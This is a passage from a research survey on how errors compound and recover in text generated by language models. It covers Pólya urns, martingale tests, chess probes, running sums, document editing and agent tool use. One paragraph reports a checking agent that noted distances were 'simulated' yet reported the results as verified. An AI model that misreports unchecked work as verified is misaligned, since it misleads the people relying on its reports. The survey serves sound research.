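Here b measures how strongly the model follows its own text, and a negative b means it compensates. Suppose 10 per cent of the colour words in human writing are "green", and a biased model adds 2 percentage points to the chance of green at every choice.

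| Response to earlier green (b) | Long-run share without the bias | Long-run share with the bias |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 10% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 30% |

Compensation reduces the bias from 2 percentage points to 1.3, while strong imitation multiplies it by ten. At b = 1 the model behaves like a biased Pólya urn, and the share has no equilibrium below 100 per cent.

The text may have to be very long to get near that limit. If every earlier colour word counts equally, each new one changes the share less as the text grows. At b = 1, the share would rise only from 10 to about 24 per cent as the text went from 100 colour words to 100,000. The drift would be faster in a model that relies mainly on recent text, or if the response were more than proportional, so that a small majority of green made green much more likely. Franchini discusses a market with that feature, in which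 each customer looks up three earlier purchases and usually buys the product that most of those customers chose. If customers follow the majority 90 per cent of the time, one of two equally good products ends up with about 85 per cent of sales, and which one it is depends on chance differences in the early purchases.

The same reasoning applies to errors. If the training text contains writers of every degree of carelessness instead of two kinds, the model's estimate of the writer's carelessness comes to follow the error rate in its own text. Any constant excess over that estimate then pushes the error rate up. There is no threshold to cross, but the rise slows as the text grows.

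Which response a model learns should depend on how people write, and human writing often reinforces itself. A word that has appeared once in a document is more likely to appear again, which linguists call burstiness. *Modelling Word Burstiness in Natural Language* (2017) describes this with a generalised Pólya urn. In a text about a forest, many mentions of green are a good reason to predict more, so an accurate predictor would often amplify its own bias.

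### Tests of the martingale property in language models

The argument that beliefs stay level on average holds only for an ideal predictor, and several groups have tested how closely real models come to one. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used sequences whose order carries no information, such as flips of one coin. For such sequences, the martingale property means that the prediction for a later flip, averaged over whatever the model might write in between, must equal the prediction for the next flip. This requirement doesn't apply to ordinary prose, since the second chapter of a story may rightly differ from the first.

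Falck and colleagues gave six models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4, sequences of simulated coin flips to continue. In the main test, each model received 50 flips and generated 25 or 100 more. They compared the results with those of an ideal learner that starts with no preference about the coin's bias, which makes the same predictions as the Pólya urn with one ball of each colour. Over 25 flips, most models stayed within the range expected of this learner, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over 100 flips, more models fell outside that range. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the main test except GPT-3.5 failed clearly.

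The failures on longer runs may not be gradual drift. Falck and colleagues note that even a small chance of ceasing to act like the ideal learner at each step becomes large over a long run, by the independent-error formula, so they kept most runs short and designed the tests to tolerate outliers. The models are also several generations old, and coin flips have no quality that could decline.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran the test on multiple-choice questions, where they could read the model's probability for each option directly. They told a model to answer one question many times in a list, so that each answer became part of the input for the next. In their example, which used Llama-3.1-8B and a commonsense question, the average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Starting the list with a few answers the model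 had generated independently reduced the shift, as did further training that rewarded consistency.

A model's predictions can level off and still be much less accurate than the same model's answers to direct questions. On the common-sense benchmark, the model's list-based answers were 50 per cent accurate, compared with 78 per cent when Kim and colleagues asked each question directly. Accuracy returned to 78 per cent when the list began with five independent answers. The instruction to write a list may have caused part of the loss, so the result does not isolate the effect of feedback.

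He and colleagues tested whether a model's opinion moves predictably as it reasons. A second model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and scored the confidence it expressed, from 0 to 1. They then fitted a line to the changes:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for an ideal reasoner. An ideal reasoner that starts out 80 per cent confident may well end up certain, but it will end up certain of the opposite often enough that its average confidence stays at 80 per cent. A positive M means that high starting beliefs tend to rise more than low ones.

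M was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, which covered six models, three system prompts and three kinds of question. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts of real events and 0.103 for contested opinions. When M is 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.8 gains 0.05 more at each step of reasoning than one that starts at 0.3. In forecasting, a higher M was associated with less accurate predictions.

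Random mistakes by the judge would not explain these results, because noise in the measured starting belief lowers the slope. Style might explain some of them, since an argument that opens tentatively and closes firmly looks like growing confidence even if the model's internal estimate never changed. The scores therefore show reinforcement in what the text expresses, but are weaker evidence of reinforcement in what the model represents.

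*Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a different result with a similar name, which has no bearing on decline. It sums, over a whole text, the differences between the tokens a model draws and the probabilities it gave them. This sum averages zero for any model that samples from its own distribution. If feedback has raised the probability of "green" to 90 per cent, the model writes "green" 90 per cent of the time and the difference still averages zero. This follows from the definition of sampling, so it holds equally for a model whose text has collapsed.

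Together, the tests by Falck, Kim and He and their colleagues show that real models depart from the ideal, so the martingale argument doesn't guarantee that the quality of their text stays the same. The tests don't measure whether this makes the text worse.

### A chess model that represents the players' skill

Chess gives unusually clean evidence of what a model represents, because every player has a rating and an engine can measure how well the model plays. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) trained two small transformers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess, written as plain strings of moves such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The models learned only to predict the next character, and the data did not include the rules or the players' ratings. The larger model, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal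 moves 99.8 per cent of the time and scored 64 per cent against the lowest level of the chess engine Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win.

Knowing how strong a human player is helps to predict their next move. To test whether the models had learned to estimate skill, Karvonen trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. Using activations from turns 25 to 35, the probe was right 90.5 per cent of the time for the larger model and 88.6 per cent for the smaller one. A probe on an untrained network with random parameters was right about 70 per cent of the time, so some information about skill is easy to extract from the moves themselves, and training accounts for the other 20 points or so.

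A probe shows that information is present, but the model might not use it. Karvonen therefore computed a "skill vector" by averaging the activations from 2,000 games between strong players and subtracting the corresponding average for 2,000 games between weak ones. Adding this vector to the activations should make the model predict stronger moves, and subtracting it should lead to weaker ones. The table gives the models' scores against Stockfish over 5,000 games in each condition. In half of the conditions, the game began after 20 random moves.

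| Model and opening | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal opening | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal opening | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random opening | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random opening | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

After random openings, both models played far worse. Adding the skill vector raised the larger model's score from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent, about halfway back to its normal level, without any change to the position or the text. The model could evidently play those positions better than it did, so their unfamiliarity does not explain the whole drop. Karvonen suggests that the model treated the random moves as the work of weak players and predicted more weak moves. Consistent with this, the probe labelled 99.4 per cent of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill.

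This closely resembles the example of the careless writer. The chess model also shows the difference between representing something and stating it. Its 32-character vocabulary only allows it to write moves, so it can't output text stating that a game is going badly.

Some of this evidence is indirect. The probe had only two labels, so it had to classify even a strange game as weak or strong. The skill vector may also encode things other than skill, such as a general difference between orderly and disorderly games. And the half of the loss that remained may well be due to unfamiliar positions. Still, the vector helped much more after random openings than after normal ones, as Karvonen's explanation predicts.

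The main limitation for error compounding is that the experimenter introduced the random moves. The experiment shows that bad moves in the record lower the model's estimate of skill and that a lower estimate produces worse moves, but it does not show that the model's own blunders are frequent or bad enough to start this process. A researcher could test this by running the probe throughout games the model plays, checking whether the skill estimate falls after the model's own mistakes, and then holding the estimate fixed to see whether later mistakes become rarer.

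The same models show that errors can also arise when the text gives no sign of them. In the larger model, a second set of probes identified the contents of each square of the board with 99.6 per cent accuracy. When Karvonen erased a piece from this internal board and left the written moves unchanged, 92 per cent of the model's next moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 41 per cent without the intervention. On the real board, the share of legal moves fell from 99.9 to 85.4 per cent. A model can thus make an illegal move that is consistent with its mistaken internal board. The illegal moves in Razied's game with GPT-4 may have arisen this way, without any inference that a player was weak.

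Evidence from natural language that models represent the writer of a text dates back to at least 2017. Karvonen cites a network from that year that was trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, but whose activations could be used to tell whether a reviewer was pleased more accurately than the best existing methods. Later studies found representations of truthfulness and emotion in Llama models. Tone and truth are closely related to quality, but a model can represent a sentence as false without treating the writer as unreliable, and it would predict more errors only if it treated the writer as unreliable.

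## Experiments in which earlier mistakes lead to later ones

Random opening moves made Karvonen's chess models play worse, and researchers had already seen similar effects in text. In 2021, OpenAI reported that Codex, its code-writing model, produced worse code when the code in its prompt contained bugs. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) described models that gave a false answer and then defended it with more false claims. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found that three later models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all solved fewer spatial reasoning problems when the conversation already contained a wrong answer.

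None of these results shows how much of the decline in a long text comes from earlier errors in that text. A model may also get worse because its input is longer and it has more to keep track of. To separate the two effects, researchers have to vary the number of past mistakes while keeping the length the same.

### A running sum with inserted errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning to test whether earlier mistakes lead to later ones. The model receives a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user supplies one word, and the model must add that word's number to a running total and reply with only the new total. If the total is 46 and the next word is worth −68, the right reply is −22.

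A single mistake makes the later totals wrong even if the model does all the later additions correctly. Sinha and colleagues therefore measured turn accuracy, which counts a reply as correct if it makes the right change to the model's previous total. If the model replies −12 instead of −22 and the next word is worth 84, a reply of 72 counts as correct, although the true total is 62.

Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters first did the task without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on, although by the independent-error formula, a constant error rate of about 4.5 per cent per turn would also give about a 50 per cent chance over 15 turns. The models stayed nearly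 perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers, so the difficulty lay in keeping a total while doing both.

To find out why turn accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the model has no past mistakes to imitate, so any fall in accuracy since turn 1 must come from the length of the conversation. Any further fall as the share of errors rises must come from the mistakes, because the length stays the same.

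Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right 98 per cent of the time at turn 1. At turn 100, it is right 90 per cent of the time if its history has no errors and 70 per cent of the time if half its earlier replies are wrong. Length then accounts for a loss of 8 percentage points, and the earlier mistakes account for another 20.

In the experiment, accuracy fell both as the number of turns grew and as the history contained more errors. Larger models lost less accuracy over many turns, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model) were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But their accuracy still fell steadily as the share of inserted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this tendency self-conditioning. Their main claim is that larger models still have it, and in one place they say it increases with size.

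Their explanation is similar to the example of the careless writer. They suggest that increasing a model's size does not help because larger models are better at following the patterns in their context.

The experiment measures how strongly past errors affect accuracy, but the harm in ordinary use also depends on how often the model makes errors when its history contains none. Suppose a model gets 4 per cent of turns wrong after an error-free history, and every 10 percentage points of errors in the history add 3 points to this rate. The formula used for the long-run share of green objects then gives a long-run error rate of 4 / (1 − 0.3), or about 5.7 per cent. If every 10 points of past errors add 8 points instead, the rate settles at 20 per cent.

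### Why thinking may protect a model

Some Qwen3 models can think before they reply, writing out reasoning that the software then removes from the conversation. With thinking enabled, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable regardless of the share of errors in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers and may weaken the tendency to produce text that resembles what came before. Alternatively, the models may work out each turn from scratch because their earlier reasoning is no longer in the context. Sinha and colleagues inspected the reasoning and found that the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

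Another of their experiments does not distinguish between these explanations. Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step still did worse after a history with errors. But unlike the Qwen3 models, they had not learned to think through reinforcement learning, and their earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation because they stopped reasoning without it. A better test would leave a thinking model's earlier reasoning in the conversation. If the training protects the model, errors in the history should still do no harm.

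Experiments by Nam and colleagues suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, does not automatically teach a model to disregard wrong answers earlier in a conversation. They trained small models on questions with known answers, then tested them on conversations that contained three wrong replies. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters averaged 43 per cent on three tests of social reasoning before training and 46 per cent afterwards. When the training conversations also contained wrong answers, it reached 63 per cent. The gain on logical questions was much smaller, from 40 to 43 per cent. These models did not write long chains of reasoning, so the result may not apply to models that do.

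Sinha and colleagues also do not explain how they scored the running sum after a wrong reply. If a thinking model ignores its earlier answers, it has to add up all the numbers again, which gives the true total. Under the definition of turn accuracy, that total would count as a mistake because it is not the previous reply plus the new number. If they compared replies with the true total instead, a model without thinking that added correctly to a wrong total would have been marked wrong, and part of the measured self-conditioning would be an old error carried forward.

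Thinking also does not protect every model on every task. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the models that did worse in Nam and colleagues' tests, even though it was allowed up to 2,048 tokens of thinking, but that limit may have affected the result. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that lengthening the input with additional context made reasoning models less likely to start checking their own work. Prompting them to check everything again improved their answers, but it helped less when the additional context was still there.

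Sinha and colleagues also tried to reduce self-conditioning in other ways. Showing the model only the most recent turns helped, but this works only because the latest total contains everything the model needs. It also shortens the input, which may explain part of the improvement. Telling the model to recheck its previous total helped the Gemma3 models in early turns, until the additional text filled their context window. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

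Thinking also greatly increased how much work a model could do in a single turn. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed when they had to add more than six numbers. GPT-5 with thinking could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If errors were independent and permanent, GPT-5's figure would imply about one error in every 10,000 additions.

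### Repeating a wrong answer

In the running sum, every turn has a new answer. Nam and colleagues studied a simpler situation, in which the model is asked the same question again after a wrong answer. They presented the wrong answer as either the user's suggestion or the model's own earlier reply, sometimes repeated it over several turns, and left it uncorrected.

On 43 spatial reasoning problems, accuracy fell by an average of 39 per cent when the user suggested the wrong answer and 37 per cent when that answer appeared as the model's own. On programming problems, the falls were 45 and 36 per cent. The programming test used only problems that each model had failed at its first attempt, so its results are weak evidence of how the models would do on a typical problem.

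Nam and colleagues gave three small open models six multiple-choice tests and found that accuracy fell more when wrong replies were repeated. Averaged over the tests, one wrong reply reduced accuracy by 10 to 42 per cent, depending on the model, and five reduced it by 24 to 62 per cent.

Much of this damage came from the model copying the wrong option it was shown. Nam and colleagues inserted a randomly chosen wrong option into four-option, graduate-level science questions and counted how many of the model's wrong choices matched it. If wrong choices had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, about 33 per cent would have matched.

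| Model | Matches after 2 wrong replies | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 45% | 94% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 67% | 83% | 90% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 87% | 90% | 94% |

Correct examples also reduced variety. Nam and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 a working program five times and then asked it to solve the same problem in 50 separate attempts. On three of the five problems, it wrote exactly the same program every time. Without the example, it had written between 3 and 27 different programs for each of those problems.

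The model therefore does not need to infer that the writer is careless. It repeats what is already in the recent text, which does harm when that text is wrong. This is closer to the loops that Holtzman and colleagues measured. Copying is a less natural explanation for the running sum, because an old total rarely differs from the new one by the right amount, so repeating it would look out of place.

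Whether the wrong answer was attributed to the model or the user also had some influence. Nam and colleagues asked models for a yes or no on controversial claims. The models reversed their usual position in 28 per cent of replies when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier reply, and in 18 per cent when it appeared as the user's view. They did so in less than 5 per cent of replies when the opposite view did not appear at all.

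### Carrying an old error forward

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested, among other things, whether a model carries a single error forward through a ledger of 400 records. For each record, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with thinking turned off had to write the number of records so far, copy a code in capital letters, add two numbers and copy a random token. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead. The model's replies stayed in the conversation.

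In 20 runs, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed the count in one of the model's replies, after about 100 steps, to 10 more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and was still 10 too high when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. In another 20 runs with the same change, each later message included a reminder of the correct count, and the model returned to it within two steps every time.

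By Sinha and colleagues' measure of turn accuracy, the uncorrected runs would contain no new errors after the change, because the model added 1 to the count at every step. The inserted error persisted without making the model less accurate, as in Kääriäinen's row of copied digits. Serval also notes that the task required the model to carry the count forward, so the model was partly following instructions when it continued from the wrong number.

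A second experiment tested whether errors in one part of a reply spread to other parts. Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The count failed in all 20 runs, and on one of the two computers, 5,072 of the 8,000 replies contained a wrong count. However, the error rate for codes and sums was 0.58 per cent, compared with 0.77 per cent without the irrelevant text. This difference could be due to chance, and on the other computer the data are consistent with an increase of up to about 60 per cent.

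If any error made the model write like a careless person, the other parts of its replies should have become clearly worse, and they did not. But the wrong counts may be poor evidence of carelessness, because most of them followed correctly from the number before and would look consistent to a reader who saw only nearby lines.

Some errors in the ledger also became more common without any earlier mistake. In the original runs, the risk of a first error in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19 per cent per step in the first half to 1.1 per cent in the second. Some late duplicates were harder to recognise because the original record was up to 300 steps back, and the model also began to report new codes as duplicates. When Serval counted only steps before the first mistake of any of these kinds, the risk still rose, from about 0.1 to 1.3 per cent. That estimate is based on five late errors, but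 it fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that length reduces performance somewhat even when the history contains no errors.

### Conversations and documents that go wrong

In 2025, Philippe Laban and colleagues studied conversations in which the user reveals a task a little at a time. According to Nam and colleagues' summary, the models often committed to an answer before they had enough information. The models' own earlier wrong answers could substantially reduce the accuracy of their final answer, even when the user's last message completed the task description.

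These errors are more natural than inserted ones, because the models made them in response to a plausible user. But their effect is harder to isolate, because the instructions are also spread over several messages. Rerunning the same conversation without the wrong answers, but with the instructions still spread out, would show how much harm the wrong answers did.

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit real documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes and sheet music. They paired each edit with an instruction to reverse it, so a perfect model would restore the original document. For example, a model might split a ledger into files by category and then merge them again in date order. Each edit ran in a new session, so the model never saw its earlier replies, and only the document could carry errors from one edit to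 the next.

A program scored how closely the document matched the original after each pair of edits. The last column of the table shows what the score would have been after 20 edits if every pair had preserved the same share as the first.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | After 20, if the first rate had continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
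| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |

Damage to the average document accumulated more slowly in later edits, although Laban and colleagues describe the errors as compounding. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20.5 points over the first ten edits and 6.4 over the last ten. If existing damage made each later edit more harmful, the losses should have accelerated. GPT-5's losses did accelerate somewhat early on. It preserved 91.5 per cent of the document in the first pair of edits, but only about 88 per cent of what remained in each of the next two pairs.

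But an average can hide compounding in particular documents. Most models could edit Python code without loss, while other kinds of document deteriorated badly. Once a fragile document has lost most of its content, it has little left to lose, so the average falls more slowly. The models also had to repeat some edits, because most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits. Laban and colleagues could test for compounding directly by giving a model the same instruction for an intact document and a damaged one, then comparing the new damage.

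GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost equal after two edits but almost 16 points apart after 20. A short test can therefore be a poor guide to how a model will perform over a long run, even when the model has no memory of its earlier steps.

### Agents that leave the usual path

Agents make errors naturally in tasks with many steps, but it is often unclear which steps are errors. Sinha and colleagues searched existing annotated failures for cases where an agent's earlier mistakes seemed to lead to later ones. They estimated that this happened in roughly 20 per cent of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33 per cent on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48 per cent on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. In one case, a shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The estimates depend on the annotators' explanations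 and how the researchers interpreted them, so they show that the pattern is common but not that earlier mistakes caused later ones.

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, used a simpler test that does not require anyone to judge each step. The data came from the Toolathlon benchmark, in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using tools such as calendars, spreadsheets and databases. For each task, Lee identified the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by models from other families. Lee counted a call to any other tool as a departure from the usual path.

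After a model made a call that was off the path, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the path too. The average rate of off-path calls was 18.1 per cent. The estimate is based on 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls from cases in which a model succeeded at a task on some of its three attempts and failed on others. The association was somewhat stronger in failed runs (24.7 points) than in successful ones (20.7 points). Lee concludes that departures from the path make further departures more likely.

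The calculation allows each run its own average rate, so runs that are unusual throughout do not produce the result. A difficult stretch within a run would, even if no call influenced the next. Suppose that an agent chooses an unusual tool 5 per cent of the time during the easy three-quarters of a run and 45 per cent of the time during a difficult quarter, perhaps because a website is not working. An unusual call probably belongs to the difficult stretch, where the next call is also more likely to be unusual. The chance of another unusual call is therefore about 35 per cent after an unusual call and 11 per cent after a normal one, a difference of 24 points, which is slightly more than Lee found.

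Calls to the same tool also tend to cluster. An agent that takes a valid but uncommon route may need the same uncommon tool several times in a row. Lee reports that after an error, agents retried the same tool about 47 per cent of the time. If that tool was off the usual path, the retry was too, whether or not the first call had made the agent's judgment worse.

Lee's stronger evidence compares successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. This removes differences in task difficulty, which *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) identifies as a possible confounder in systems that predict run failure. Successful runs stayed closer to the usual set of tools, but the difference became clear only in the second half of the run. Lee argues that this timing rules out a single bad choice at the start and supports gradual drift. The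 timing would fit equally well if the failed runs had met an obstacle halfway through.

Runs that departed from the path early had also been following it less closely before their first departure. Lee takes this as a sign of continuous drift but concedes that some other feature of those runs could have caused both. Lee proposes copying a run partway through, steering one copy back towards the usual tools and leaving the other alone. A researcher could test the figure of 22.7 points directly by copying a run just before a tool call, making one copy use a usual tool and the other an unusual one, and comparing what the agents do next.

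*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced individual mistakes through 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 74 of those runs, the agents kept a wrong belief or plan and reused it. The mistake typically occurred in the first fifth of the run, but its consequences became visible much later. This is compatible with the late difference in Lee's data, since an agent can act on a false belief for a long time while using all the usual tools.

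In 68 runs, the agents' own records contained evidence against the error before the final failure, but agents acted on it in only 7 of them. In one case, an agent responsible for checking the work noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An AI model annotated the runs, and no human checked its consistency. The study also included only failed runs, which makes agents look worse at correcting themselves than they are, because agents that act on contrary evidence often succeed.

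### Inserted, natural and inherited errors

When a researcher inserts an error and changes nothing else, any difference in what follows must come from the error. However, inserted errors may be more frequent or more obvious than the ones the model would make. Some of Sinha and colleagues' histories contained only wrong answers, which a good model would almost never produce on this task. For mathematics and programming, Nam and colleagues more realistically used each model's most common wrong answer, but repeating it for five turns is unrealistic.

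Natural errors avoid that problem, but one weakness can cause several of them without any influencing the others. A model that handles leap years incorrectly may get three dates wrong in the same text, and it would get the third wrong even if someone had corrected the first two. Counting how often errors follow errors would then overstate how much earlier mistakes cause later ones. A fair test would be to let the model make a mistake, copy the conversation, correct the mistake in one copy and have the model continue both. Serval's experiment with the count comes close, except that the mistake was inserted.

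Taking the earlier mistake from a different model also helps rule out a shared weakness as the cause of both mistakes. If a model usually answers a question correctly but fails after reading another model's mistake, the text is the likely cause. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of handover in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, but they varied what the second model learned about the mistake, not whether the mistake had happened.

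Pakhomov and colleagues used 319 tasks in which one model had entered a wrong value in a plan, such as the wrong meal for one day of a week. A different model, GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5, then took over. The researchers measured how many of the next two or three values that needed attention were correct when the task ended. The second model got 66 per cent right with a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value, and 51 per cent with a note of the same length that contained no useful information.

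They also rewrote the first model's history to show it entering the correct value, but left the wrong value in the plan. Recovery fell from 50 per cent with the original history to 44 per cent. If errors in the text were the main source of harm, recovery should have risen. It probably fell because the second model, reading the false history, had no reason to repair the plan. In 272 of the 319 tasks, the wrong entry was itself one of the values that counted towards the score.

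In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues gave agents tasks in a set of simulated everyday apps and varied both the record and the state of the apps. When a change to a database had not taken place, a message reporting success lowered the agents' success rate to 28 per cent, from 45 per cent with a message reporting failure. When the change had taken place, the success message raised the rate from 38 to 49 per cent. Sinha and colleagues' error-free histories could not do similar harm, because the running-sum task had no database or plan outside the conversation that the record could misdescribe.

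## How generated text recovers from errors

Recovery is a return to correct or normal text after an error. It takes several forms, each of which violates a different premise of the argument that errors compound. The table applies each form to the false sentence "It reached Leeds at ten".

| Form of recovery | What happens after "ten" | Premise it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting back | The text continues in ordinary English, but the time stays wrong | Deviation persists or grows once it has begun |
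| Stated correction | The model adds "no, eleven" | An error spoils the answer permanently |
| Backtracking after an outside check | A program rejects "ten", deletes it and has the model try again | Nothing can leave the text |
| Restarting | The model continues from a clean or shortened context | Later predictions depend on everything written before |

One form of recovery does not guarantee another. A text can return to fluent English and still be false, and restarting the model from a summary does not help if the summary still contains the error.

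### Returning to ordinary text

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, He, Zhang and colleagues measured how well a model recovers from errors. The paper also includes the experiment with shuffled opening passages. To measure recovery, they trained a transformer on about 50 million words of Wikipedia, then gave it the first 20 tokens of a real article and 20 to 60 further tokens, either from the article or from the model itself. The model wrote another 20 tokens, and they scored how closely these resembled real Wikipedia text.

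If errors accumulate, the model should write worse after its own text than after real text, and the gap should grow with length. The table shows the BLEU score after real text divided by the score after other text, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Text before the continuation | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.998 | 1.003 | 1.001 |
| Real text with its words shuffled | 1.059 | 1.082 | 1.102 |

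The model's own text did almost no harm at any length. Human raters also found little difference, rating the quality of the continuations 3.61 out of 5 after 60 tokens of real text and 3.59 after 60 tokens of the model's. Shuffled text did more harm, but the harm shrank when the model generated some text before scoring began. This recovery corresponds to a negative g in the recursion for deviation.

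These results are weak evidence about long texts, because the longest passages had about 100 tokens. Cao, Valiant and Liang later found that entropy rose over the course of 1,024 tokens. The scores also measure how closely text resembles Wikipedia, not whether it is true, and He and colleagues point out that a model that made no use of its context would pass their test.

### Why text is steadier than generated video

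Models that generate video frame by frame also use their own output as input, and the video can blur and collapse within seconds. *On "Error Accumulation" in Causal AR World Models*, a blog post by a video generation researcher, gives two reasons why language models are less affected.

One reason generated text can recover from errors is that it consists of discrete tokens. Suppose a video model gives a patch of sky a brightness of 0.51 when the correct value is 0.50. The next frame builds on 0.51, and if every frame adds the same error, the brightness reaches 0.75 after 25 frames. A language model that gives "left" a probability of 0.51 instead of 0.50 has made an error of the same size. But if the software then draws "left", the text contains a word that a perfect model could also have written, and the next prediction starts from text that doesn't contain the error.

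Sampling turns a small error at every step into a small chance of a wrong token, which may be a large error. It therefore makes text more stable only if the model can recover from an occasional wrong token.

Language models also train on so much text, including bad text, that few inputs are entirely new to them. According to the post, the largest commercial video models now stay coherent for much longer too, and one smaller model drifted less on common subjects such as a walk through a city. Broad training data may therefore matter as much as discrete tokens, although the post relies on experience rather than measurements.

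Video researchers have also trained models on their own output, a method called self-forcing. The original version generated about five seconds of video in training, and in most later tests its output collapsed after about a dozen seconds. Errors that appear only after 30 seconds never arose in training, so the model could not learn from them.

### Lessons from a model's own mistakes

When a model trains on its own output instead of by teacher forcing, it sometimes writes "ten", and the training method then scores the text that follows.

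In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward for the whole answer. Suppose a model answers the question about the train 16 times. Ten answers give "eleven" at once. Six begin with "ten", and two of those then say "no, eleven". A program gives a reward of 1 to each answer that ends with the right time and 0 to the rest, so the average is 0.75. A common method subtracts this average from each reward and makes tokens more or less probable according to the difference. The difference is +0.25 for every token in a right answer and −0.75 for every token in a wrong one.

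| What the model wrote | Sum of the differences |
|---|---|
| "eleven" at once | 10 × 0.25 = +2.5 |
| "ten" | 2 × 0.25 − 4 × 0.75 = −2.5 |
| "no, eleven" after "ten" | 2 × 0.25 = +0.5 |
| Anything else after "ten" | 4 × −0.75 = −3 |

The model learns both to avoid the mistake and to correct it. But rewarding the two corrected answers reinforces the mistake as well as the correction. If the model had corrected all six, every answer would have earned the same reward, and training would not have changed the model's habit of writing "ten".

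The reward affects whether a model learns to retract its errors. The sequence-level training that Ranzato and colleagues proposed in 2015 rewarded overlap with a reference text. A sentence containing "ten, no, eleven" therefore scores worse than one with only "eleven", and the model learns mainly to avoid errors. Reinforcement learning for reasoning, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rewards the final answer, so a model can still earn the reward after making a mistake and retracting it.

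On-policy distillation scores every token. The student generates a text, and the teacher computes its own probability for each token in it. Suppose the student gives "ten" a probability of 0.03 and the teacher gives it 0.001. The penalty is the logarithm of the ratio, 4.9 bits, and training makes "ten" less likely next time. If the student then generates "no" with a probability of 0.01 and the teacher gives it 0.30, the penalty is −4.9 bits, and training makes this correction more likely. As with DAgger, the benefit depends on the quality of the expert's advice, which here comes from the teacher.

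*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a training procedure that can delete generated text. The procedure divides each answer into segments and scores the uncertainty of each one from the entropy of its tokens. If the score is above a threshold, the procedure erases the segment and the model rewrites it from the same point. The threshold rises with each attempt, and after a set number of attempts the segment stays regardless of its score.

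This raised average accuracy on seven mathematics tests by 2.9 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 2.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter one, compared with the best rival training method. The gain is useful but does not end the "curse", because the method can erase hesitant text but not a confident false statement, which has low entropy. Wang and colleagues also measure each disturbance by how much less probable the chosen token was than the most probable token. Greedy decoding, which always picks that token, never causes a disturbance by this measure, yet it traps reasoning models in loops.

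### How often reasoning models correct themselves

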